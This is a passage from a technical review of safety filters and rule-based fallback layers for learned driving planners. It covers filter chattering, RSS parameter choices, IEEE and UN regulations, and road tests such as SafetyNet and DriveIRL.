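| 0.2 s | 20.2 m/s | 43.8 m | 44.3 m | −4 m/s² |
| 0.3 s | 19.8 m/s | 43.8 m | 42.0 m | +1 m/s² |
| 0.4 s | 19.9 m/s | 43.8 m | 42.6 m | +1 m/s² |
| 0.5 s | 20.0 m/s | 43.8 m | 43.2 m | +1 m/s² |

The planner raises the speed until the required gap exceeds the actual gap. The layer then brakes for a single step, which lowers the required gap by more than 2 m, so the next proposal passes and the planner raises the speed again. The last row is the same as the first, and the cycle repeats every half second.

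Over a full cycle the gap changes by only 2 cm and the average speed is exactly 20 m/s, so the margin and progress both look normal. But the acceleration jumps by 5 m/s² twice every half second. Jerk, the rate of change of acceleration, would be around 50 m/s³ if the brakes could respond that fast.

The full-braking response makes the chatter in this example worse, but filters that make the smallest possible correction also chatter. In *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2023) studied the kind of predictive filter they later used in the drone training experiment. Because this filter minimizes only the first correction, it lets the vehicle get very close to the limit before making a large correction. The controller then drives the vehicle toward the limit again.

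Chattering is also a safety problem. The filter's guarantee holds only if the error in its vehicle model stays within a bound, which engineers may have estimated from smooth driving. Rapid switching can push the error past that bound.

### Looking further ahead

The remedy Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested is to minimize future corrections as well:

$$\min_{u_0,\,u_1,\dots}\ \sum_{j=0}^{M-1} w_j\,\lVert \pi(x_j) - u_j \rVert^2$$

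Here π(*x_j*) is what the controller would propose *j* steps from now, *u_j* is the action the filter plans for that step, and *M* is the number of steps the filter considers. The ordinary filter has *M* = 1. The weight *w_j* was 0.85 to the power *j*, so later corrections count less. To predict the proposals, the filter simulates the controller on its model of the vehicle, starting from the current state.

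A Crazyflie drone flew along a line with a controller that was set to swing it 1.5 m to each side, while the filter allowed only 0.75 m. The tests also included a filter with *M* = 1 and an extra penalty on changes in the executed commands. The table gives averages over five flights of 497 time steps.

| Filter | Rate of change of commands | Largest correction | Steps corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
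| none | 2.59 | none | none |
| *M* = 1 | 30.26 | 0.46 m | 76 |
| *M* = 1, with rate penalty | 15.86 | 0.44 m | 299 |
| *M* = 2 | 23.21 | 0.45 m | 81 |
| *M* = 5 | 13.69 | 0.42 m | 175 |
| *M* = 10 | 6.18 | 0.30 m | 194 |

Having the filter look ten steps (0.4 seconds) ahead reduced the rate of change by 80% and shrank the drone's oscillation near the limit from 16.3 cm to 3.6 cm. But the filter intervened in 39% of time steps instead of 15%, because it started correcting earlier and more gently.

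Counting interventions would therefore rank these filters in the wrong order for comfort, and using that count in training could distort what the planner learns. If every corrected step carried a fixed penalty, the planner's total penalty would be about 2.6 times as large under the smoothest filter as under the one that chatters most. If the penalty grew with the square of each correction, the total under the smoothest filter would be about half as large as under the one that chatters most.

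The drone used a classical controller with no learned components. The team tested learned controllers, PPO and SAC policies, only in a simulated task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, alongside the classical controller. Looking further ahead reduced the rate of change of commands by up to 73% and the largest correction by up to 52%. The learned policies had not adapted to the filter, so the results don't show whether a planner trained with it would chatter less to begin with.

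Longer prediction also has practical drawbacks. Solving the filter's problem took 7% longer with *M* = 2 and 60% longer with *M* = 10. The filter needs the controller's outputs for states the system hasn't reached, so the controller can't be a human driver. A planner that drives from camera images could supply these outputs only if something generated the images it would receive in those states.

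The rate penalty was a less selective remedy. The filter with the penalty substantially changed the cart controller's fast but safe movements, while the other filters left them alone. In a car, a filter like this could soften a quick but safe swerve.

### Abrupt corrections on a full-size car

A correction can be violent even if it happens only once. Leung and colleagues (2020) measured this in *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Planning Frameworks for Human-Robot Vehicle Interactions*, using X1, a full-size test car driving at about 8 m/s. X1 had to change lanes beside a virtual car that a person steered with a joystick and deliberately swerved toward X1. X1's planner was probabilistic and hadn't trained under either of the filters tested.

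Both filters used a precomputed safety value, which estimates how far apart the two cars would be at the worst moment if X1 took the best possible evasive action and the other driver did their best to hit it. A value of −0.3 means an overlap of 30 cm. Once the value fell to 0.05, one filter switched to the strongest possible avoidance maneuver, while the other kept following the planner's trajectory as closely as it could without letting the value fall further.

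The switching filter scored highest on safety, but it often braked heavily and swerved sharply, and in one run it took X1 far outside its lane. The gentler filter was almost as safe while staying near the plan, and passengers would have felt forces close to those under a controller with no collision avoidance. But it is designed only to keep the value above zero, so it doesn't restore a margin once the other car has used it up.

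With both filters, the safety value still fell below zero. In one run it dropped from about 0.5 to −0.3 within a few tenths of a second. The calculation assumed X1 could change its steering instantly, but turning the wheels from one extreme to the other takes about two seconds. A buffer larger than 0.5 might have given the steering time to respond, but Leung and colleagues note that X1 then couldn't have completed the lane change even beside a careful driver.

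They also simulated two ways of keeping X1 away from a wall at the edge of the road. When the controller took the wall into account along its whole planned path, X1 steered back smoothly. When a constraint took effect only near the last safe moment, X1 braked almost to a standstill and then turned its wheels as far as they would go.

Looking ahead worked less well in another simulation, with a moving car. The controller predicted that the other car would keep its speed and heading. That car curved into X1's lane instead, and the two collided. The filter that considered the worst case avoided the crash. For a planner in traffic, longer prediction can make corrections smoother, but it is a poor replacement for a worst-case check when the predictions may be wrong.

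### Filters correcting human drivers

Racing pushes drivers toward the limit much as a progress reward pushes a planner. Oh, Lidard and colleagues (2025), in *Safety with Agency*, put 83 people in a racing simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. One group had a last-resort filter, which took complete control when its learned safety value reached zero. Another had a smooth filter, which looked for the action closest to the driver's that satisfied

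$$Q(x,u) \ge \gamma\, V(x)$$

where *V* is the current safety value and *Q* is the value if the car takes action *u*. With γ = 0.7, the value can fall by at most 30% in one step, or a thirtieth of a second. A third group drove without help.

| | Smooth filter | Last-resort filter |
|---|---|---|
| Share of driving time with an intervention | 30.3% | 19.7% |
| Average change to the driver's input | 0.184 | 0.305 |

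The change combines steering, throttle and brake, each on a scale from −1 to 1. As on the drone, the smoother filter intervened more often but made smaller corrections. It also produced significantly less jerk than the last-resort filter, and its jerk didn't differ significantly from that of unassisted driving. Drivers felt more in control with the smoother filter.

Lap times didn't differ significantly between groups, so the smooth filter didn't measurably reduce speed. It reduced off-track incidents compared with no filter, but its advantage over the last-resort filter was too small to distinguish from noise.

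Everyone then drove for five more minutes without help. Average lap times got worse in both groups that had used a filter and improved in the group that hadn't. Oh and colleagues suggest that drivers may have come to rely on the filters. But the difference wasn't significant, and ten minutes of assisted driving is a short time to form a habit.

In *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle*, Dallas, Lew and colleagues (2026) tested a learned filter on a real car. A person tried to race the car around a small oval while the filter adjusted the steering and motor torque to keep it on the track. Steering corrections reached 0.6 radians, or about 34 degrees at the wheels, which is most of the car's steering range. The filter also cut the torque by more than 1,200 Nm as the car entered the turns, and the car's speed fell from 13.5 to 9.7 m/s.

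These corrections are very large, but not necessarily late. The turns had a centerline radius of 12 m. Driving around them at 13.5 m/s would need a sideways acceleration of about 1.5 g, more than ordinary tires can provide, while 9.7 m/s needs about 0.8 g. The driver was asking for a nearly impossible speed, and the filter slowed the car before the turn. Dallas and colleagues report no jerk figures and no comparison with another filter on the real car, so the test provides little evidence of how smooth the corrections were.

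### Filters correcting learned drivers

Chattering is a greater risk with a neural network planner than with a human driver, because the network can reverse its command at every time step. People can turn a wheel only so fast, so a filter that stays close to their input keeps some of its smoothness.

In a smaller test within the motorsport study, Oh and colleagues replaced the human drivers with a policy trained to overtake and raced it for ten minutes at each of ten values of γ, from 0 to 0.9. Higher values made the filter act earlier, which reduced jerk and sudden changes in the controls but increased how much the filter altered the policy's commands overall. The best compromise was 0.7, the value already chosen for the human drivers, although that result depends on weighting the three measures equally. The test shows how to tune a filter around a fixed planner, but it doesn't show how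 a planner adapts because the policy didn't learn during the races.

Tearle, Wabersich and colleagues (2021), in *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control*, let a network learn while a filter was active. Their car was a 1:28 scale model on a track 80 cm wide, and the filter planned 0.75 seconds ahead. The filter applied a small penalty for changing commands, to reduce rapid switching at the limit, but gave much more weight to matching the proposed command. They report no runs without the penalty, so its effect on rapid switching in this car is unknown.

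In the first round of training, the network tried to cut corners, and the filter intervened many times. A few rounds later there were almost no major interventions, and the car followed a line close to the expert's. The network probably didn't learn this from the corrections, because DAgger trained it on the expert's actions, not the filter's. The expert maximized progress while staying on the track, so copying it well removed the need for corrections but didn't teach the network to leave extra room. Tearle and colleagues also had a person drive the car with a joystick, and the filter kept it on the track even when the driver deliberately steered at the wall.

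### Comfort costs and planners that expect the filter

Engineers can also change the planner instead of the filter. Oh and colleagues describe filter-aware planning, in which the planner predicts when the filter will step in and changes course early enough to avoid it. A planner could also learn to do this by training under the filter, but only if the reward penalizes chattering. In the car-following example, the chattering car makes exactly as much progress as one that holds a steady 20 m/s. Both would be optimal under the filtered-MDP theorem of Oh and colleagues if the reward measured only progress.

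A comfort penalty on jerk breaks the tie if training applies it to the executed action. The planner in the example proposes a constant 1 m/s², so its proposals have no jerk, and a penalty on them would be zero even while passengers were being thrown back and forth. A penalty on the executed action would favor holding a steady speed.

The drone training experiment suggests that exposure to the filter during training isn't enough to ensure smooth flight. On the real drone, the controller trained with the filter and a weak penalty for corrections flew less smoothly than the best controller trained without the filter. A stronger penalty removed most of the difference but slightly lowered the controller's return.

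A comfort cost may also create some margin if the traffic in training varies, much as noise did in the invented car-following case. If the leader sometimes slows to 19 m/s, the planner must keep an extra 2.4 m to avoid a sudden correction, which puts it only 0.12 seconds farther behind the leader.

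## Parameter studies of the safety envelope

An RSS rule needs values for how fast the car reacts and how hard both cars can brake. If the planner drives at the rule's limit, those values determine how closely it follows the car ahead. In the constrained-optimization example, a planner whose reward favored a 30 m gap kept a 43.2 m gap only because the base-case values set that minimum.

### One change at a time

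This table shows the base case at 20 m/s recomputed with one value changed at a time, and with two changed in the last row. The last column is the number of vehicles that pass per hour, 3,600 × 20 / (*d* + 5), if every car in the lane is 5 m long and follows exactly at the distance limit *d*.

| Change | Safe distance | Time gap | Vehicles per hour per lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (base case) | 43.2 m | 2.16 s | 1,495 |
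| follower guarantees 6 m/s², not 4 | 23.9 m | 1.19 s | 2,492 |
| follower reacts in 1 s, not 0.5 | 62.6 m | 3.13 s | 1,065 |
| leader brakes at 6 m/s² at most, not 8 | 34.8 m | 1.74 s | 1,808 |
| both cars brake at 6 m/s² | 15.6 m | 0.78 s | 3,502 |

A busy highway lane carries roughly 2,000 vehicles an hour. A lane full of base-case cars would lose about a quarter of that flow, or nearly half with a reaction time of 1 s. The cars in the last row are tailgating, although 6 m/s² is a believable value for either car on its own.

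The follower's guaranteed braking matters more than the leader's hardest braking. Raising the follower's value by 2 m/s² shortens the distance by 19 m, while lowering the leader's by the same amount shortens it by 8 m. One advantage is that developers can test their own car's brakes, whereas they cannot control the car in front. Stronger braking can also offset a slower reaction. A car that takes 1 s to react but guarantees 6 m/s² needs 40.6 m, nearly the same as in the base case.

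The loss of traffic flow also depends on speed. In the base case, a lane carries 1,743 vehicles an hour at 10 m/s, 1,495 at 20 m/s and 1,225 at 30 m/s, because the difference between the two cars' stopping distances grows roughly with the square of the speed. With guaranteed braking of 6 m/s², the flow stays between 2,300 and 2,500 vehicles an hour at all three speeds.

A planner keeps to these spacings only if it would otherwise drive closer, so the planner that prefers 30 m would not close in to 23.9 m. If an engineer raises the guaranteed braking without retraining the planner, one that leaves the spacing to the layer will close in as soon as the value changes, but one that learned to hold 43.3 m by itself will probably stay there.

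### Fitting the values to recorded traffic

One way to choose RSS parameter values is to look at how people drive. Naumann and colleagues (2021) analyzed the parameters for car-following on German highways, and *A Parameter Analysis on RSS in Overtaking Situations on German Highways* (Königshof, Oboril and colleagues, 2022) analyzed them for overtaking. *eRSS-RAMP* (2024), which builds a motion planner on an extended RSS, cites other studies that calibrated RSS on recordings of everyday driving or evaluated its efficiency on freeways.

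The share of human driving that breaks the rule means little without the parameter values used to calculate it. A driver following at 20 m/s with a gap of 30 m is 13 m too close in the base case, but has 6 m to spare if guaranteed braking is 6 m/s². At that speed, changing this one value reclassifies every driver with a gap between about 24 and 43 m.

*Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) is an example of how researchers settle on a set of values. It tests formal descriptions of dangerous traffic situations on RWTH Aachen's *highD Dataset*, which contains drone recordings of more than 110,000 vehicles at six places on German highways. The positions are typically accurate to within 10 cm, precise enough to measure the gaps between vehicles. The paper assumes a reaction time of 0.6 s, acceleration of up to 5 m/s² during that time, guaranteed braking of 6 m/s²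 and a leader that brakes at up to 8 m/s².

The guaranteed braking in this set doesn't come from a brake test. The paper chose it to make the RSS distance roughly match *halber Tacho*, a German rule of thumb that the gap in meters should be half the speed in km/h. For two cars at the same speed, the match is good:

| Speed | RSS distance with these values | *Halber Tacho* |
|---|---|---|
| 72 km/h | 32.0 m | 36 m |
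| 100 km/h | 48.3 m | 50 m |
| 130 km/h | 68.5 m | 65 m |

The 6 m/s² figure therefore reflects German driving custom more than what any car's brakes can do. The paper also kept only pairs of cars that started at a safe distance and later broke the rule, so the selected recordings can't show how often drivers follow it.

A deeper problem with fitting to following distances is that several sets of values produce the same gap. From the base case, an engineer can get a gap of about 35 m by lowering the leader's hardest braking to 6 m/s², raising the follower's guaranteed braking to about 4.7 m/s², or assuming that the follower doesn't accelerate while it reacts. The engineer can't distinguish these options using recordings of steady following at 20 m/s. Behind a stationary car, though, the first option requires a gap of 68 m and the other two about 60 m.

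*SafeCast* (2025), a model that forecasts the motion of other vehicles, estimates the RSS limits on acceleration and braking from those vehicles' past trajectories. It doesn't use fixed limits because they vary with wet or dry roads, weather, vehicle mass and driving style. It still uses a fixed reaction time of 0.8 s on highways, which would lengthen the base-case distance to 54.7 m.

People rarely brake as hard as they can, so ordinary traffic recordings tend to understate braking limits. Underestimating the follower's limit is safe because it lengthens the required gap, but underestimating the leader's is dangerous because it shortens it. If the hardest braking in a recording is 6 m/s² and the engineer enters that value for the leader, the planner may follow 34.8 m behind a car that could brake at 8 m/s², for which the required gap is 43.2 m.

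### What IEEE 2846 requires and leaves open

For a set of traffic scenarios, the IEEE 2846 standard (IEEE, 2022) defines the minimum assumptions about the reasonably foreseeable behavior of other road users that developers must consider in their safety models. One such assumption is how hard a leading car might brake.

Two developers could both account for a lead vehicle that brakes hard but choose different values for its braking, 6 and 8 m/s², and get following distances of 34.8 m and 43.2 m. A separate recommended practice, IEEE 3321 (IEEE, 2024), describes ways to find suitable values for a given situation, update them as the situation changes, and validate them by checking how the safety model behaves with them.

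The standard's minimum assumptions are about other road users. They don't set the automated car's own reaction time or guaranteed braking, the two values with the largest effects in the first table. IEEE's working group also places perception and prediction errors outside the standard's scope. A planner at the limit of the safety envelope is most exposed to these errors. The group states that the standard doesn't guarantee the safety of the whole system.

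The 2022 edition is still active. IEEE has approved an amendment, 2846a-2025, which the working group lists as pending publication. The amendment's scope has the same exclusions.

### Two model drivers in UN Regulation 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) gives numerical limits for automated lane-keeping systems, which drive at up to 130 km/h on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate opposing traffic. For cars at speeds up to 60 km/h, the minimum time gap rises from 1.0 s at 7.2 km/h to 1.6 s at 60 km/h. Above 60 km/h, the system must keep the following distance required by the country where it drives.

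At 60 km/h, the required gap is 26.7 m, compared with 32.6 m under RSS with the base-case values. The system must still avoid a crash if the leader brakes fully at that gap. With the other base-case values unchanged, the system would have to guarantee braking of about 4.7 m/s² instead of 4 m/s².

An annex then describes two model drivers, called performance models, for judging whether a competent and careful human could have prevented a crash in a given situation. The car doesn't have to drive the way either model does, but the models help determine which crashes it has to avoid. They differ in what prompts them to brake and in how hard they do it:

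| | Performance model 1 | Performance model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reacts behind another car when | the leader brakes harder than 5 m/s² | the gap is shorter than a calculated distance |
| Delay before braking | 0.4 s to perceive the risk, then 0.75 s | 0.75 s |
| Strength of braking | 7.6 m/s², reached within 0.6 s | in proportion to the risk, up to 6 m/s² |

The driver in the first model does not respond to a short gap until the leader brakes. If both cars travel at 20 m/s and the leader suddenly brakes at 8 m/s², this driver needs a gap of about 30 m to avoid a crash. According to the annex, a time gap of 2 s, or 40 m at this speed, is enough if the leader brakes at up to 1 g.

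The second model compares the gap with two distances:

$$d_{\text{safe}} = v_r\tau + \frac{v_r^2}{2\,b_{\text{comf}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2\,b_{\text{lead}}} + d_1, \qquad d_{\text{unsafe}} = v_r\tau + \frac{v_r^2}{2\,b_{\text{max}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2\,b_{\text{lead}}}$$

The reaction time τ is 0.75 s, and comfortable braking, *b*_comf, is 4 m/s². The follower's maximum braking, *b*_max, is 6 m/s², and the leader's, *b*_lead, is 7 m/s². The term *d*₁ is the 2 m gap that should remain once both cars have stopped. The two distances are similar to the RSS distance but leave out acceleration during the reaction time. At 20 m/s they are 38.4 m and 19.8 m.

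The response is very different from that of RSS, however. The model doesn't brake at all when the gap is long, and it brakes harder as the gap moves from the safe distance toward the unsafe one. (The formula adds the 2 m again when it makes the comparison, so braking starts at 40.4 m.) For two cars that both travel at 20 m/s:

| Gap | RSS, base case | Performance model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 42 m | at least 4 m/s² | none |
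| 35 m | at least 4 m/s² | 1.2 m/s² |
| 30 m | at least 4 m/s² | 2.2 m/s² |
| 20 m | at least 4 m/s² | 4.0 m/s² |

A second check raises the braking toward 6 m/s² if the follower is closing in dangerously. An override layer built on this rule would make small corrections near its limit, so it should chatter less than the one in the car-following example. Those small corrections also weaken a planner's incentive to stay clear of the limit.

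The models differ most when another car cuts in. Suppose the automated car is driving at 20 m/s and a car travelling at 10 m/s moves into its lane. Under Model 1, the cut-in counts as a danger only once the time to collision falls below 2 s, which is a gap of 20 m. The driver in Model 2 can start to brake at about 62 m if the other car's sideways movement puts the two on a collision course. The driver in Model 2 may therefore be able to prevent a crash that the driver in Model 1 can't, and the annex lets the assessor take guidance from either model.

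The regulation's main text sets a third threshold for cut-ins. If the other car's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 s, the system must avoid the crash whenever the time to collision exceeds

$$\frac{v_{\text{rel}}}{2 \times 6\ \text{m/s}^2} + 0.35\ \text{s}$$

where *v*_rel is the difference in speed. In this case the threshold is 1.18 s, or a gap of about 12 m. That is less than a fifth of the 62 m that RSS would require in the base case, but the two numbers do different jobs. RSS says when the car should start to brake, while the regulation says when a crash counts as the system's failure.

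### Needless braking or misplaced trust

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed RSS partly to set a minimum standard that every self-driving car must meet and that people can inspect. The formula is inspectable because anyone who knows its values can work out what the car should do behind a truck and argue that a value is wrong, which isn't possible with the weights of a neural network.

Strict parameter values can make a car overly cautious. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020), which argues for RSS, acknowledges that such a car would be safe but not very useful, and would worsen traffic flow and annoy other drivers. The paper treats the parameters as a way to set a "culturally sensitive balance between safety and usefulness", adjusted to what people expect where the car drives.

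A planner that keeps a 43.2 m gap on a busy road leaves room for another car to cut in. If a 5 m car does so at the same speed and leaves 19 m on either side, nobody is in immediate danger. But the base-case rule makes the following car brake at 4 m/s² or harder until it has slowed to about 16 m/s, and the drivers behind have to react. UN Regulation 157 instead requires the system to restore the gap at the next opportunity without harsh braking, unless an emergency maneuver becomes necessary.

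With loose parameter values, the car relies on its brakes and tires performing as the rule assumes. Suppose the rule assumes the car can always brake at 6 m/s² or more and the planner follows at 23.9 m, but worn brakes limit the car to 4 m/s². If the leader brakes at 8 m/s², in the rule's worst case the follower hits it at about 12 m/s, or 45 km/h.

The effect of wet roads is less clear-cut, because they usually affect both cars. If the road limits both to 5 m/s², the leader also takes longer to stop, and a gap of 16.6 m is enough. The planner at 23.9 m is still safe, even though its assumption about its own brakes is wrong. A stationary obstacle has no stopping distance to offset the car's longer one. At 20 m/s, the loose rule requires a gap of 48.9 m to an obstacle, but a car that can brake at only 5 m/s² needs 56.6 m and would hit the obstacle at almost 9 m/s. The biggest danger on a wet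 road is therefore a stopped vehicle or a leader with much better tires.

Both published performance models specify how quickly braking builds up on a road with a friction value of 1.0, which means excellent grip, so they don't show what to assume for wet roads. The annex lists road condition and weather among the factors an assessor may add. The regulation requires the system to adapt its speed to bad weather but gives no formula.

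Changing the values with the weather, which is close to what *SafeCast* does for forecasting, seems the natural compromise, but it creates a new problem for a planner that drives at the limit. If the layer lowers the car's guaranteed braking from 6 to 4 m/s² in rain while the leader's stays at 8 m/s², the required gap jumps from 23.9 m to 43.2 m. A planner that follows at 24 m is suddenly 19 m too close, and the layer brakes the car to below 17 m/s on a road that has just become slippery. An engineer could avoid this by phasing in the new value. The engineer could also vary the values during training and give the planner the current ones as inputs, since a planner trained under a single set of values has no experience of a changing limit.

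Strict values are the better default where the automated car's braking is uncertain, because the main drawback of excessive caution is that it annoys people. But using one strict set in all conditions leaves a lot of usable road empty, probably most of all on fast highways, judging by the figures for 30 m/s.

### Who chooses the values

Developers have mostly chosen the parameter values for RSS. Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, part of the documentation for its RSS software library, describes the constants as "not yet defined and open for discussion/regulation". The library provides initial values, which users can change during evaluation or after release. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios* likewise lists prompting discussion among the aims of RSS.

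This flexibility is sensible for a research library. In a product, a software update could change a car's following distance by 20 m even if the planner stayed the same, and could leave the planner operating under a safety layer it never trained with.

Authorities published values in UN Regulation 157, but newer rules rely on them less. On June 24, 2026, the UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted Regulation No. 185 and a parallel technical regulation for automated driving in general. Neither prescribes fixed performance metrics, according to *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026). The manufacturer must show in a documented safety case that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, reports that when the drafts came before the forum in March, a co-chair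 of the drafting group said they rely more on safety management and monitoring than on strict pass/fail criteria.

A good argument for this approach is that a fixed table can't cover every vehicle, road and climate, and a manufacturer that only has to meet a number may do no more than that, as a planner does. The drawback is that the values move into the safety case. Sandhu and colleagues write that manufacturers submit the safety case and report safety data to authorities, but mention no duty to publish either.

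The older regulation remains in force alongside the new one, and its current amendments are still the 01 series, from January 2023. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) lists a proposal, due for a vote in June 2026, that would stop the older regulation from applying to lane-keeping systems approved under the new rules. In September, according to GlobalAutoRegs, the responsible working party sent further changes, on safety management and on approval across several countries, to a vote in March 2027. None of these proposals would alter the two model drivers.

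The new framework also assumes that the software won't change how it drives by learning in the vehicle in real time, so a planner would adapt to a new set of values only when the manufacturer retrains it. UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers must monitor performance continuously and equip vehicles to record safety-relevant data. If those records include gaps and speeds, an authority could check whether a fleet clusters at a limit. Outsiders could measure the gaps from the roadside, but they couldn't infer the assumptions behind them. A car that follows at 35 m might have better brakes than the base case, or it might just use a more optimistic assumption about the car in front.

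## Road tests of learned planners with a rule-based fallback

In most of the training experiments, the planner learned while an override was active. For SafetyNet, Vitelli and colleagues added the fallback layer only after the planner had learned to imitate human drivers. The planner can't have learned its mistakes from the fallback, so SafetyNet shows how much correction the planner needed before it could adapt to the layer.

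### SafetyNet in simulation and in San Francisco

Vitelli and colleagues recorded 380 hours of driving in Palo Alto and San Francisco and trained the planner on 300 of them. The training loss compares the planner's positions with the human driver's and penalizes jerk and sharp curvature, but it has no term for the fallback.

On the car, the fallback layer first checks whether the car can physically follow each proposed trajectory, using limits on acceleration, jerk, curvature and steering that the team usually tightened for comfort. It then checks for traffic violations, such as running a red light, ignoring the right of way or leaving the drivable surface. Finally, it rejects any trajectory that overlaps with the predicted movements of other road users or leaves too little distance, time to collision or time headway.

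When a trajectory fails any check, the layer generates a short list of alternatives that follow the lane and hold a speed, keep a distance or make an emergency stop. It discards those that fail the same checks and executes the remaining one closest to the planner's proposal. The car therefore makes an emergency stop only if no closer alternative passes.

The team measured the effect in simulation, using the 80 hours of recordings they had kept out of training. Simulated cars could slow down to avoid a collision but otherwise followed their recorded paths.

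| Events per 1,000 simulated miles | Planner alone | With fallback | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 | −95% |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 | −40% |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 | −92% |
| Passive driving | 213.9 | 277.0 | +29.5% |

The well-known 95% reduction in collisions comes from simulation, where coming within 5 cm of another road user, an obstacle or the road's edge counted as a collision. Close calls fell by much less, perhaps because some avoided collisions became close calls. Collisions and close calls combined fell by 70%.

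Uncomfortable braking became much rarer, even though rule-based corrections are often abrupt. It probably became rarer because SafetyNet's fallback also replaces jerky proposals with smoother ones. The drawback was more passive driving, which the team counted whenever the car was over 5 m/s slower than the human had been and had fallen behind the human's position.

With the fallback on, safety events stayed close to zero even for planners trained on less than 50 hours of data. Vitelli and colleagues consider this an advantage because developers can put an immature planner on the road sooner. But it also makes a poor planner hard to tell from a better one in results with the fallback on. Similarly, the drone controllers scored alike until someone switched off the filter.

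In downtown San Francisco, the system drove more than 150 miles with safety drivers on board. The fallback was in control for about 7.9% of the driving time. It also steps in over comfort limits and traffic rules, so this figure doesn't measure how often it prevented a crash. The distance was too short to confirm the simulated collision rates. At those rates, 150 miles would produce about 14 collisions without the fallback and fewer than one with it, so even driving that distance without a collision would be weak evidence that the combined system was safe.

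The team also examined what triggered the fallback in simulation. The planner cut corners too closely and seemed to treat large vehicles as if they were car-sized. Near traffic lights, it sometimes failed to yield to oncoming traffic. The team traced this failure to artificial disturbances they had added to the car's position during training. These weaknesses are common in imitation learning and don't suggest that the planner was relying on its safety layer.

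The fallback had gaps too. In one simulated case, the planner drove close to the center line, which no rule forbade. An oncoming vehicle then suddenly changed speed, and the fallback could no longer keep a comfortable distance. A planner trained with the fallback on could have learned to drive near the line all the time, because the fallback did not correct this.

### DriveIRL on the Las Vegas Strip

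*Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues, 2022) describes DriveIRL, a planner from the self-driving company Motional, as "less reliant on a fallback layer" than SafetyNet. A hand-written generator produces 50 to 150 trajectories along the route, ranging from braking at 5 m/s² to accelerating at 1.5 m/s². A safety rule filters out the unsafe ones before a small neural network picks the best of the rest. This is a form of action masking, so the filter never has to replace the planner's choice.

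The network learns by inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from human driving. It gives each trajectory τ a reward *r*(τ), and training raises the probability of the human's choice τ\* among the candidates:

$$P(\tau^*) = \frac{\exp r(\tau^*)}{\sum_{\tau} \exp r(\tau)}$$

To check a candidate, the filter assumes that the car follows it for one second and then brakes, building up gradually to 2.5 m/s². It also assumes that other vehicles brake at 3.5 m/s² from the start. The candidate passes if the distance to the vehicle ahead never falls below 1.5 m.

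Suppose both cars are traveling at 10 m/s. Holding speed requires a gap of about 21 m, while slowing at 1 m/s² requires about 14 m. At a gap of 18 m, the filter therefore rules out holding speed but allows slowing, and the car eases off without an emergency stop. RSS with the base-case values would require 15.7 m at this speed. DriveIRL's filter requires a larger gap for holding speed, but it assumes that the leader brakes less than half as hard as RSS does. If the leader braked at 8 m/s², the car would have to brake harder than the filter assumes.

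Phan-Minh and colleagues tested DriveIRL, with and without the filter, against the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard hand-written formula for following another car. They used 3,000 recorded scenes in which the other vehicles didn't react to the planner's car. They scored each planner on safety, comfort and progress, where higher is better, and measured its rates of collision and tailgating.

| | Safety | Comfort | Progress | Collision | Tailgating |
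|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveIRL with filter | 0.930 | 0.815 | 0.971 | 0.001 | 0.006 |
| DriveIRL without filter | 0.916 | 0.830 | 0.986 | 0.003 | 0.017 |
| Intelligent Driver Model | 0.891 | 0.898 | 0.987 | 0.005 | 0.019 |

The filter improved safety and slightly reduced comfort and progress. Its clearest effect was on tailgating, which fell by about two-thirds. Even without the filter, DriveIRL had fewer collisions than the hand-written model.

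They also tested both versions on the Las Vegas Strip, in heavy traffic with aggressive cut-ins and busy hotel entrances. Without the filter, the car drove itself for 8.8 of 11 miles. The safety driver made mandatory takeovers at construction zones, bus stops and for emergency vehicles, and took over twice more because of undesired behavior. With the filter, the car drove itself for 6.9 of 8.5 miles, and all the takeovers were mandatory. The difference in takeovers for undesired behavior could easily be chance. Even if the filter had no effect, there would be about a one-in-five chance of seeing no such takeovers in 6.9 miles.

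The claim of lower reliance is plausible, since DriveIRL drove in dense traffic without a filter, while Vitelli and colleagues report unfiltered driving for SafetyNet only in simulation. But DriveIRL's task was also easier. The team removed scenes with lane changes from its data, and the generator proposes only trajectories that follow the route and respect the car's physical limits. Leaving the road and steering too abruptly, two of the main causes of intervention in SafetyNet, should therefore be rare however the network scores the trajectories. Phan-Minh and colleagues also don't report how often the filter removed the network's top-scoring trajectory, which would be the figure most comparable to SafetyNet's 7.9%.

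A safety check also influenced DriveIRL's training. For each recorded scene, training first removes candidates that may be unsafe, then treats the remaining candidate closest to the human's path as the human's choice. When Phan-Minh and colleagues skipped the first step, the simulated collision rate rose from 0.001 to 0.036, and tailgating from 0.015 to 0.049. So the planner that drove the Strip without a filter had learned from examples that had passed a safety check, much like the racing policies that used a filter as a teacher.

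### Learned planners and checks in production

Companies that sell automated driving describe similar designs but publish far fewer measurements. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a separate onboard layer that checks trajectories from a generative model. The large model behind the system represents the scene partly as explicit objects and lanes, so the layer can check trajectories against them. The same model also produces signals for validating trajectories, so the planner and the layer may share some perception errors even though they are separate components.

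Waymo added in August 2026 that the layer itself uses techniques such as reinforcement learning. If Waymo retrains the layer as well as the planner, the planner has to adapt to a limit that can change between releases. Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard software, defended this kind of design in an interview for Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), saying that even the best AI models still hallucinate.

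Waymo also trains its planner by reinforcement learning in simulation, where another model, the Critic, evaluates its driving. Waymo doesn't disclose whether the validation layer is on during those runs. If it is, the planner could learn to rely on it.

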